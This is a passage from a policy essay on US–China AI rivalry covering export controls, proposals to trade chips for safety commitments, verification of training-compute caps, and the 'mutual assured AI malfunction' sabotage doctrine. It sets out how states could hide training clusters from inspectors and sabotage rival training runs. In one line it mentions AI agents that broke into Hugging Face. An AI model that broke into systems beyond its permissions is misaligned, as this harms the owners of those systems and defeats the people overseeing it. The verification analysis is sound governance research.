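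China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times, so it could retaliate by letting the ban resume. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The truce ends before then, so the two governments could still bargain over how strictly Washington applies the rule.

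### Amodei's case for keeping the lead

Amodei wants both tight export controls and coordination with China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and summarises his September essay, which starts from the danger of a Chinese lead. Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to take risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he thinks a Chinese lead could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows.

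On this view, the lead gives the labs time to work on safety, and export controls give them more. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". According to InfoCom, in November he asked for no chips or chipmaking equipment for China, no remote access from China to data centres, better protection for model weights and firmer action against distillation. He says the United States should seek coordination "while also holding the line on export controls".

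The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (May 2026) recommended a similar mix of narrow talks and maximum pressure. It argued that Beijing worries mainly about falling further behind and much less about terrorists using AI, so goodwill alone would not produce cooperation.

Jervis's account of cooperation partly supports Amodei, since a state with a margin of safety can take a chance on a rival. But that margin also alarms the rival. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. He also asks what the United States is supposed to lead in, since China could have weaker models and still put AI into more factories and weapons.

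The plan also gives Beijing little reason to coordinate, because the controls would stay even if China agreed to a limit. Amodei would presumably answer that China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. That fear may be enough for an incident hotline, which he has praised, but it is less likely to be enough for a limit on training.

### Goldstein and Salib's threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using the same power to negotiate a deal instead. They claim that China will never sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. The United States would give up its power to hold China back, and in return both countries would slow down.

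Some invented payoffs show why the proposal needs both the threat and the mutual terms. Suppose China values carrying on as it is, with a fair chance of catching up, at 5. A deal that slows both countries but still lets China catch up is worth 4 to China, and a deal that keeps it second for good is worth 1. Without a threat, China refuses both deals. If the United States can credibly throttle China's chip supply, so that having no deal is worth only 2, China accepts the mutual deal but still refuses the one that keeps it second. Without the mutual terms, the threat only makes the race more hostile.

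The proposal therefore asks Washington to give up its lead, which Amodei's does not. A waiting period of equal length for both countries would roughly preserve the American lead, but a common ceiling, like the one OpenAI suggested in November, would let China catch up while the American labs waited at the limit. Goldstein and Salib's condition points towards something like the ceiling. President Trump would have to accept that neither country wins, although he told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

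The threat could also backfire. Even if American officials meant throttling only as a bargaining tool, Chinese officials would probably see another attempt to hold China back, and might invest in domestic chips before any talks began. If that brought China's payoff from having no deal back up to 4, the threat would have achieved nothing.

### Containment, self-sufficiency and spoiled talks

Chinese critics say that export controls and calls for an AI slowdown both serve to contain China. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays interviews by China's Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who doubts that any company will slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, China would like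 it to remove its "containment measures", including export controls. He said that dialogue on sensitive technology first requires political trust.

Some Western writers share part of this criticism. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci accepts that the controls may be justified, but thinks that stressing the Chinese threat also makes cooperation politically harder in the West. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants safety talks kept entirely separate from the economic contest, since "existential risks can't become bargaining chips."

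The evidence that controls spoil talks is mixed. Technology restrictions took up part of the 2024 meeting in Geneva, which produced no joint statement. But Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen two days after Washington issued the November rule. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls. If so, Beijing may cooperate partly because of the controls, though its offers on AI so far have been very modest.

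The critics have a stronger case on self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* found that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive to make its own technology. Huang used to argue that the United States should therefore keep China dependent by selling it chips. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* replies that China already depends on American chips, as the smuggling shows, and is still investing heavily in its own. Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, so the controls probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway.

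### Have the controls widened the gap?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI depend on what they measure. The 2026 Stanford AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one in performance, according to Sputnik. In May, the Council on Foreign Relations put China eight months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, cites the research group Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. It adds about two months to that figure, because American labs often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. A small difference in scores can mean a delay of several months, since the last few points on a test can take a long time to gain.

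Bloomberg reported in September that China had steadily narrowed the gap with the United States despite the controls. According to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk* (2026), Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the controls have failed. By contrast, a Hindustan Times column says the American lead was widening even before November, and cites a Reuters report that the newest measures slowed Chinese progress within weeks, though that is very early to judge their effect.

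By one estimate, Chinese AI labs would be about twice as far behind American labs if they could not copy American models. ChinaTalk draws on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top US labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting the computing power Chinese labs rent abroad. On past trends, that should give the US labs a lead of about 13 months, but the think tank estimates that distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, cuts this by about half, or 6.5 months. If this is right, the shortage of chips does hold Chinese labs back, and distillation hides much of the effect. The evidence on distillation is thin, so the estimate of half is rough.

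Chinese labs may also have had more American chips than the controls were meant to allow. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading American models, a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government disputes this. If the official was right, Kimi K3's performance is evidence that labs can get around the controls, not that chips are unimportant.

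Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. Its ratios are not directly comparable with the 16 above, because it counts all the computing power in the United States and all that Chinese firms can use, not just that of the top labs. These are its projections for 2030:

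| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lets Chinese firms rent US chips through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforces tight controls and withdraws H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given growth in Chinese chip production, the gap is wider under tight controls. The argument about self-sufficiency matters only if the controls themselves speed up that growth. In the extreme case, where tight controls lead to fast growth and loose ones to slow growth, the ratio is 5 either way. So on Rhodium's figures, controls don't leave the United States worse off by 2030, but they could gain it nothing while costing Nvidia sales and inviting retaliation. If China made its own chips, the United States could also no longer threaten to cut off its supply, which matters more to Goldstein and Salib's plan than to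 Amodei's.

ChinaTalk's estimates complicate Amodei's premise that American labs can slow down only by as much as they lead. If 16 times the computing power (four doublings) gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives a little over three months. American labs that gave up half their computing power for safety's sake would then lose about three months of lead. Delaying releases would reduce their lead even less. If they held back new models for six months, Chinese labs would have six fewer months of fresh models to learn from, and the ranking of labs might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its labs without a deal with China. The earlier calculation assumed that a follower keeps its speed when the leader pauses, but a follower that learns from the leader's products slows down too.

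### What would make a threat or a promise believable

A threat to restrict chips is credible if the United States can carry it out and would still want to after China refused. The November rule makes the threat easier to carry out by closing off access to rented chips, provided that officials in Malaysia or Thailand enforce it (checking where chips are is a separate problem). Whether the United States would still want to carry it out depends on how China responds. In 2025 Washington announced tough measures and then withdrew several after China cut off rare earths, so a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to expect another retreat. The Straits Times notes that Trump's opponents in the new Congress want stricter controls, which could make the threat more believable because Trump could say he had no choice.

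A threat also has to be conditional. Once Washington has imposed a control, it can no longer threaten to impose it and can only promise to lift it, but US officials said before Shenzhen that the controls were not up for negotiation. Washington can still threaten to withdraw the H200 licences or tighten the limits on chipmaking tools.

China has reason to doubt American promises to relax chip controls. Within a year, the Trump administration banned the H20, licensed it, and then cleared a stronger chip for export, and Congress or the next president could reverse course again. Beijing would be rash to accept a long-term limit on AI in return for a permission that might last only until the next election. Delivering the chips first would address China's doubts, but Washington couldn't take them back if China later broke the agreement.

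Rented computing power avoids some of this. If Chinese labs used chips in American-run data centres, the United States could supply them month by month and stop if they broke an agreed limit. SpaceX and Anthropic have a similar arrangement, which either side will be able to end with 90 days' notice. But Chinese officials already warn their citizens against using Claude, and they would worry that the data centres' operators could read the labs' work. China's policy is also to depend less on American suppliers.

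### Why chips spent on trade can't buy safety as well

A government can attach several demands to one threat, but meeting them all must harm the other side less than the threat would. Suppose a new American export control would do China 10 units of harm. If Washington demands mineral exports, and supplying them would do China 7 units of harm, all its other demands, including those on safety, must together do less than 3. A limit on training would almost certainly do more than that.

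The truce is roughly a trade in which Washington held back new controls and China kept its minerals flowing. If the United States now threatened the same controls to get a safety agreement, China could say it had already kept its side of a deal to avoid them, and could stop the minerals again. The money Washington asked for on the H20 and H200 also used up leverage, since any tariff a buyer pays makes the chips less attractive as a reward for anything else.

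Some analysts think a bargain is impossible because both countries see AI capability as deciding their relative power. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* argues that the two can trade tariffs and rare earths but not AI capability, and notes that chip controls were not on the agenda of the September summit. This is too strong as a general rule, because the United States did agree to sell H200s, which add to Chinese capability, in exchange for a 25% tariff.

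### Has anyone traded chips for safety?

The United States and China have made no public agreement to exchange chips for a safety commitment. The H20 and H200 licences came with payments and testing in the United States, but the published terms don't cover how buyers should test their models or what they may train. The incident channel and the spoken understanding on military AI came without any announced change to the export controls.

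This doesn't show that China would refuse such an exchange, since Washington has not publicly offered one. Before the September summit, the Americans wanted help against AI-directed cyberattacks and shared threat information, while China wanted looser controls, according to Tech Trenches. Jiang's remark also implies that China values removing the controls, though he presents their removal as a condition for cooperating, not as something given in exchange for a specific limit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states also traded restraint for technology, is only a partial precedent, because most of the states that promised not to build a bomb were far from being able to, whereas China is probably less than a year behind in AI.

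As a small first exchange, Washington could let a Chinese lab rent a fixed amount of computing power in a third country, above the new threshold, if the lab ran agreed safety tests before each release and let outsiders see the results. The United States would give up little of its lead, and China would accept a check on one company's products without agreeing to stay behind. If either side broke the terms, the other could end the arrangement at the next renewal. This would commit them to much less than a limit on training would, but the two governments would learn whether either will give up something it values in return for the other's restraint. They have not yet tested this in any of their agreements on AI.

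## How a mutual limit on AI could be checked and enforced

Washington and Beijing would each want to verify the other's restraint before giving up anything valuable for it. The easiest limit to check is probably a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a single model. Code is easy to hide, but the chips for a very large training run fill buildings and use as much electricity as a town.

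Suppose the two governments agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^27 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed international agreements that name a cap on training. Two set it at 10^27, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. The paper divides enforcement into monitoring the chips that inspectors know about, bringing newly made chips under the same monitoring, and finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. How much that matters depends on how many hidden chips a cheater needs.

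### How long a hidden cluster would take

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second at best. Training never uses all of that capacity, so this estimate assumes 40%, or 4 × 10^14. At that speed, 10,000 hidden chips would need about 250 million seconds, or eight years, to reach 10^27 operations. A hundred thousand chips would need about 290 days and draw roughly 150 megawatts with cooling included, or 100 megawatts on Koopmanschap and Barten's lower estimate. The 220,000 chips in SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre would take a little over four months at the same speed.

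Under this cap, inspectors could overlook 10,000 chips for several years without much harm, but they would have to find 100,000 within months. A lower cap is much easier to break in secret. 10,000 chips could reach a cap of 10^25 operations in 29 days, and 1,000 chips could reach a cap of 10^24 in the same time.

A cheat could also split up its cluster. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train one model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each could then replace one site with 100,000, and each small site would draw only 1 to 1.5 megawatts. Even if spreading out the work reduced the speed by 30%, the run would finish in about 14 months.

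### Counting chips and checking where they are

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. ASML in the Netherlands builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory those processors need. Monitors at those factories could record every chip as it left. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work even under a low cap, because in the worst case governments could halt production at a handful of sites. But monitors would also need access to China's factories. If Huawei makes the 750,000 AI chips a year that analysts expected, diverting 13% of one year's output would supply a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips.

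Chips that buyers already own are a bigger gap. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early, detailed scheme for checking limits on training and warned that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might never locate. Many more have been sold since. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch counted 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips could perform more than 10^27 operations in a month, though no single building could hide them.

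An inspector may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest tracking a random sample of chips from the factory to the scrapyard. An inspector would ask to see particular chips by serial number, and an owner who couldn't produce them would have to explain why.

A remote check is cheaper. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre had not been moved to Inner Mongolia. But someone who extracted the key could send replies from near the server after the chip had been moved, and a chip that doesn't reply may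 have been smuggled or may just be broken or scrapped.

### What satellites and power records can find

AI data centres are usually identified by their cooling equipment, which has to remove a lot of heat. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs an array of cooling towers that would be unusual for such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43% of larger ones.

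A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, so its cooling equipment no longer reveals that it is a data centre. A hundred chips fit into a shipping container. Joshua Clymer, a researcher, trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below that size.

Electricity records have a similar limit, because aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines use power steadily day and night, as data centres do. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. A state could hide a cluster inside a smelter, and an inspector could not detect it from the power bill. The inspector would also need the utility's cooperation, and in China the state owns the utilities.

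These results apply to operators who aren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a determined government might be able to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could run large training jobs on the sea floor, and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal them. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have built an underwater data centre, so a state that hired one would have to trust its staff to keep quiet.

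### What inspectors could learn from a chip

A visitor to a data centre sees racks of identical machines, which look the same whether they are serving customers or breaking a treaty. Shavit's answer is to make the chips keep records:

1. At random moments, the software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The timing has to be random, or the owner could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
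2. The owner keeps the copy. The chip keeps a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
3. The owner also stores a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and ask for the transcript that explains each fingerprint. They repeat parts of the training to see whether the transcript is genuine, then count the operations.

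A big training run leaves traces on so many chips that inspectors need to check only a small sample. If one chip in a hundred took part, a random sample of 230 has a 90% chance of including at least one that did. Shavit's formula also accounts for how often chips take snapshots and how long the run lasts. Under his standard assumptions, with 20 million chips as fast as an H100, inspectors looking for runs above 10^27 operations would need to examine about 1,500 chips a year worldwide. He estimates that one inspector can check 1,000 a year, so two would be enough. The required sample is inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap of 10^24 operations would require checking 1.5 million chips a year. That would take 1,500 inspectors, over five times the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

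Shavit's formula only guarantees a good chance of catching runs that reach twice the cap, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the cap doesn't show a violation. The small sample is also enough only if all the chips carry working recording software and inspectors know about all of them, and neither is true today. Some users would want exemptions because they use the same chips to run climate models, which have no weights to record.

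Chip security is another problem. Baker and colleagues describe researchers with small budgets defeating large chipmakers' protections. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's systems for confidential computing. If a flaw were built into the hardware, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

For this reason, Baker and colleagues also consider equipment outside the chips, such as power meters and devices that record traffic between servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which inspectors would use as evidence of what the chips had done. This method doesn't help with undeclared data centres.

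Power meters can reveal hidden work at a known site. Suppose a lab declares a month of customer requests that would have kept 70,000 chips busy, but its meters show 100,000 running hard. The lab then has to explain the other 30,000. But if a country declares 2 million chips and the meters are accurate only to within 5%, the margin of error is 100,000 chips, as many as in the earlier example of a hidden cluster. That country could break the cap in under a year using only chips it had declared.

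### People who might talk

A secret training run needs staff, and some of them might report it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. An agreement could encourage reporting by offering staff regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymity and rewards. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions in their accounts. Neither method needs new technology, and both could reveal hidden sites and tampering with chips.

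How well staff reporting works depends on the loyalty of the people involved, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. A government could pick a small, trusted team and watch it closely. Teams may also shrink as AI does more of the engineering, so staff reports could become less useful just when a violation would be most dangerous.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without a rival's permission by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and breaking into computers. But a government that accuses a rival based on a secret source may have to expose that source to convince others, so it may prefer to say nothing.

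### What an honest party gives away

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security affects these methods to different degrees.

| Method | What an honest state reveals | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and supply records | Who owns how many chips, and possibly a list of targets | Sellers keep records, but the two countries share no registry |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where each chip is | Feasible on chips that can sign messages securely; some older ones can't |
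| Satellite images | Little that a rival can't already see | In use |
| Power records | Electricity use at other sensitive sites | Utilities have them, but foreign inspectors have no access |
| Visits to data centres | Layout, equipment, security and perhaps nearby military work | Nuclear inspections offer a model; no AI treaty provides for them |
| Records of what chips ran | Weights, data and methods, unless only test results leave the site | Parts exist, but not a tested whole |
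| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything staff disclose beyond the agreed questions | Could start soonest |
| Intelligence | Nothing voluntarily | In use |

Who owns chips is less sensitive information than how they are used, because a list of data centres doesn't help anyone train a model. The list could help a rival military choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

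Records of what chips ran are the hardest to share, because they contain the weights and methods a rival would most like to steal. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre that both sides guard. The lab's country would control everything that leaves the building, and the inspecting country would supply and secure the machines. A lab would bring in its encrypted records, a program both sides had agreed on would check them, and only a short answer such as "under the cap" would come out. The factory-gate sensor under the INF Treaty addressed much the same problem of checking compliance without exposing secrets.

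Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Harack still argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make such rules credible without exposing secrets. Little effort had gone into this work when Baker and colleagues wrote. They found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main hardware approaches, and expected $2 million to $10 million to be announced in 2025 for a wider group of approaches.

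### Why a fixed cap wears out

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Nobody knows how fast this will continue, but suppose the number needed falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. A government that wanted to keep a certain capability out of reach would have to lower the cap every year. The table shows how this affects enforcement if the world's 20 million chips stay the same.

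| Years after signing | Operations for what first took 10^27 | Time for 10,000 hidden chips | Known chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 7.9 years | 1,500 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 2.6 years | 4,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 11 months | 14,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.5 months | 41,000 |

Inspecting known chips stays manageable, because about 41 people could inspect 41,000 a year. Finding hidden chips becomes unmanageable as better methods reduce the number of chips and the time a run needs. By the third year, a site of 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, could finish a run in about three months. By the fourth year, 1,000 chips would need only about a year, and the building housing them would look like a supermarket. A cheat with 10,000 chips who waited two years for better methods before starting would finish in under three years in total, compared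 with eight if it started immediately.

If the governments left the cap at 10^27, hidden clusters would be less of a worry, but the cap would restrain labs less. After three years, a lab could legally train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^28 operations to train when the agreement was signed. Better chips add to the problem by packing more operations into each building and each megawatt.

Baker and colleagues conclude that no one can prevent a given capability indefinitely this way. They think verification should give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before others acquire them. Governments could buy more time by limiting chip production or some research on algorithms. Limits on chip production would be easier to check because there are few chip factories.

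### Why limits on AI research are harder to check

AI systems increasingly do the research that produces better training methods, which let developers train more capable models with the same compute. An agreement that capped training but not automated research would therefore become less effective sooner. But a limit on individual runs could miss this research, because a thousand experiments of 10^24 operations each use as much compute as one forbidden run, while each stays far below the limit.

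AI research is also hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial use. When AI agents write code for their developer's next model, the chips are running a finished model, just as they do when customers ask for help with a spreadsheet. Shavit's snapshots could identify which model was running. Power readings may distinguish training from use, according to Baker and colleagues, but they are too coarse to show what the use was for. To find out, an inspector would have to read the agents' instructions and results, which describe the developer's best ideas. The inspector would also need a definition of AI research, because making a program run faster might serve a bank's website or the next training run.

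Inspectors inside labs and data centres have a better chance of noticing violations than outside monitors do. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff and question them about their projects, partly to prevent a runaway cycle of AI improving AI. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic already have some of this access, but they come from an American non-profit, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to admit the other's inspectors to its best labs soon.

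A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. Governments could limit the share of its chips that each lab may use for internal research, and check compliance by asking the lab to show that real customers use the rest. A lab could still disguise research as a customer's order, perhaps through a friendly company, so auditors would have to trace payments as well as chip use.

### What happens after someone cheats

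An inspector who finds 30,000 chips' worth of unexplained work may have found a violation, a faulty meter or a badly kept log. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding that the cluster pause, and only then imposing penalties. For a serious and proven breach, the other side could also stop complying, impose sanctions, cut off chips or attack the facility.

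Any of these responses would hurt the side that used it, and the history of the INF Treaty suggests that governments often put off such decisions for years, while a cheat with 100,000 chips needs only 290 days. Some proposals would build enforcement into the chips, which would stop working unless they regularly received a new licence. This would prevent delay, but it would also let whoever controls the licences shut down a rival's economy, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to agree before anyone could use that power.

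### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states could restrain each other without a treaty. Under their idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would not try to gain dominance through superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

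Katzke and Futerman warn that, among other dangers, the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else or lose control of its system. A rival threatened with either would have strong reasons to act first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that it would also have the means, because training runs depend on large, visible and fragile facilities. The rival could begin by covertly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, destroy data centres or power plants.

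The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which each side could destroy the other even after being struck first. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, but under MAIM a state threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. If the project finishes first, the threat may be worthless.

States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage in North Korea, and the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme. These cases are better evidence that sabotage happens than that the threat of it deters states. North Korea still built nuclear weapons, and Iran went on enriching uranium after the cyberattack. In 2025 the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

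### Can a rival see enough, and know when to act?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the question of detection, which the figures above suggest gets harder quickly as runs use more chips. A state that noticed a run on 100,000 chips six months after it began would have about 110 days to confirm what it was, decide and act. If the run used a million chips, the state would have to notice it and respond within a month. An advance in training methods might leave nothing for a satellite to photograph.

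A supporter of MAIM could reply that a state needn't be certain of finding every project, because fear of discovery may be enough to deter developers. The largest bids for dominance would probably involve hundreds of people and very large sites, and spies would have some success inside companies that worry about protecting their model weights. This reply is fairly good for the next few years, but weaker once 1,000 chips are enough for such a project.

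Setting a threshold for sabotage seems harder still. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but companies approach superintelligence in steps that also produce commercial products. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automating AI research. A planner in Beijing could treat that as a bid for dominance, a company's warning to investors, or both. Rivals will sabotage ordinary products if the threshold is too low and act too late if it is too high. A government might also keep its threshold vague to make others cautious, and then find that nobody believed in it. Wildeford rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

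Under the plan, states would announce in advance how they would respond to particular conduct. This would help with deliberate projects, but less with accidents. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead disrupted a Chinese training run, Beijing might well have responded in kind before anyone learned that it was an accident.

### Would sabotage stay limited?

The mildest forms of sabotage may not work for long. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a crash usually loses only the work done since the last copy. Subtle corruption could ruin more work, but only until engineers noticed it. Labs are also using AI to find and repair flaws in their software, which leaves fewer flaws a saboteur could exploit. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

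A strike on a data centre could kill people and would harm bystanders. An attack on Colossus 1, for example, would also disrupt Anthropic's customers, including hospitals and banks that have no part in a race to superintelligence. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends building data centres far from cities, which would reduce the deaths but not the economic damage. A nuclear-armed state might also retaliate, so the attacker would have to judge whether the rival's AI project was worse than the risk of retaliation.

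In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue, in reply to critics of MAIM, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They believe that governments will be tempted to sabotage such projects whatever scholars recommend, and that agreed precautions could make this temptation less dangerous. If they are right about the temptation, critics also need a plan for it. But even if states are willing to attack, the threat may not deter their rivals. A government that feared falling behind might respond by moving its chips underground.

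Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would also deter some states less than others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. The country with the best models will probably also have the best tools for defending its own data centres and breaking into others. Deterrence would then be weakest against the leading state, the one most able to make a bid for dominance.

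### Inspection compared with the threat of sabotage

Inspection requires each government to give foreigners, or equipment that foreigners trust, access to some of its most valuable companies, and Harack and colleagues expect the most useful tools to take years. But inspection can enforce a numerical limit, because inspectors can tell a run of 9 × 10^26 operations from one of 2 × 10^27, and they can correct a mistake by checking again.

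Two rival governments could rely on threats of sabotage now, because these require no treaty or foreign inspectors. Each would need to see what the other is building and leave lesser projects alone. They could not enforce a precise cap this way, since bombing a data centre over a training run slightly above the limit would be far out of proportion. Acting on a false alarm would also do far more harm than an unnecessary inspection.

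The two approaches can support each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want more transparency into data centres, because a government that can see its rival is running only ordinary workloads has less reason to attack. Baker and colleagues include cyberattacks and physical attacks among the possible penalties for a serious breach, but hope nobody has to carry them out. However, a government that plans to rely on sabotage has a reason to hide its data centres and study its rival's weaknesses, and either could make the rival refuse inspectors. An agreement would have a better chance if the two sides exchanged lists of their large data centres and promised not to attack those that stayed within the cap. Chips found outside the listed data centres would lose that protection, which would make hiding them riskier.
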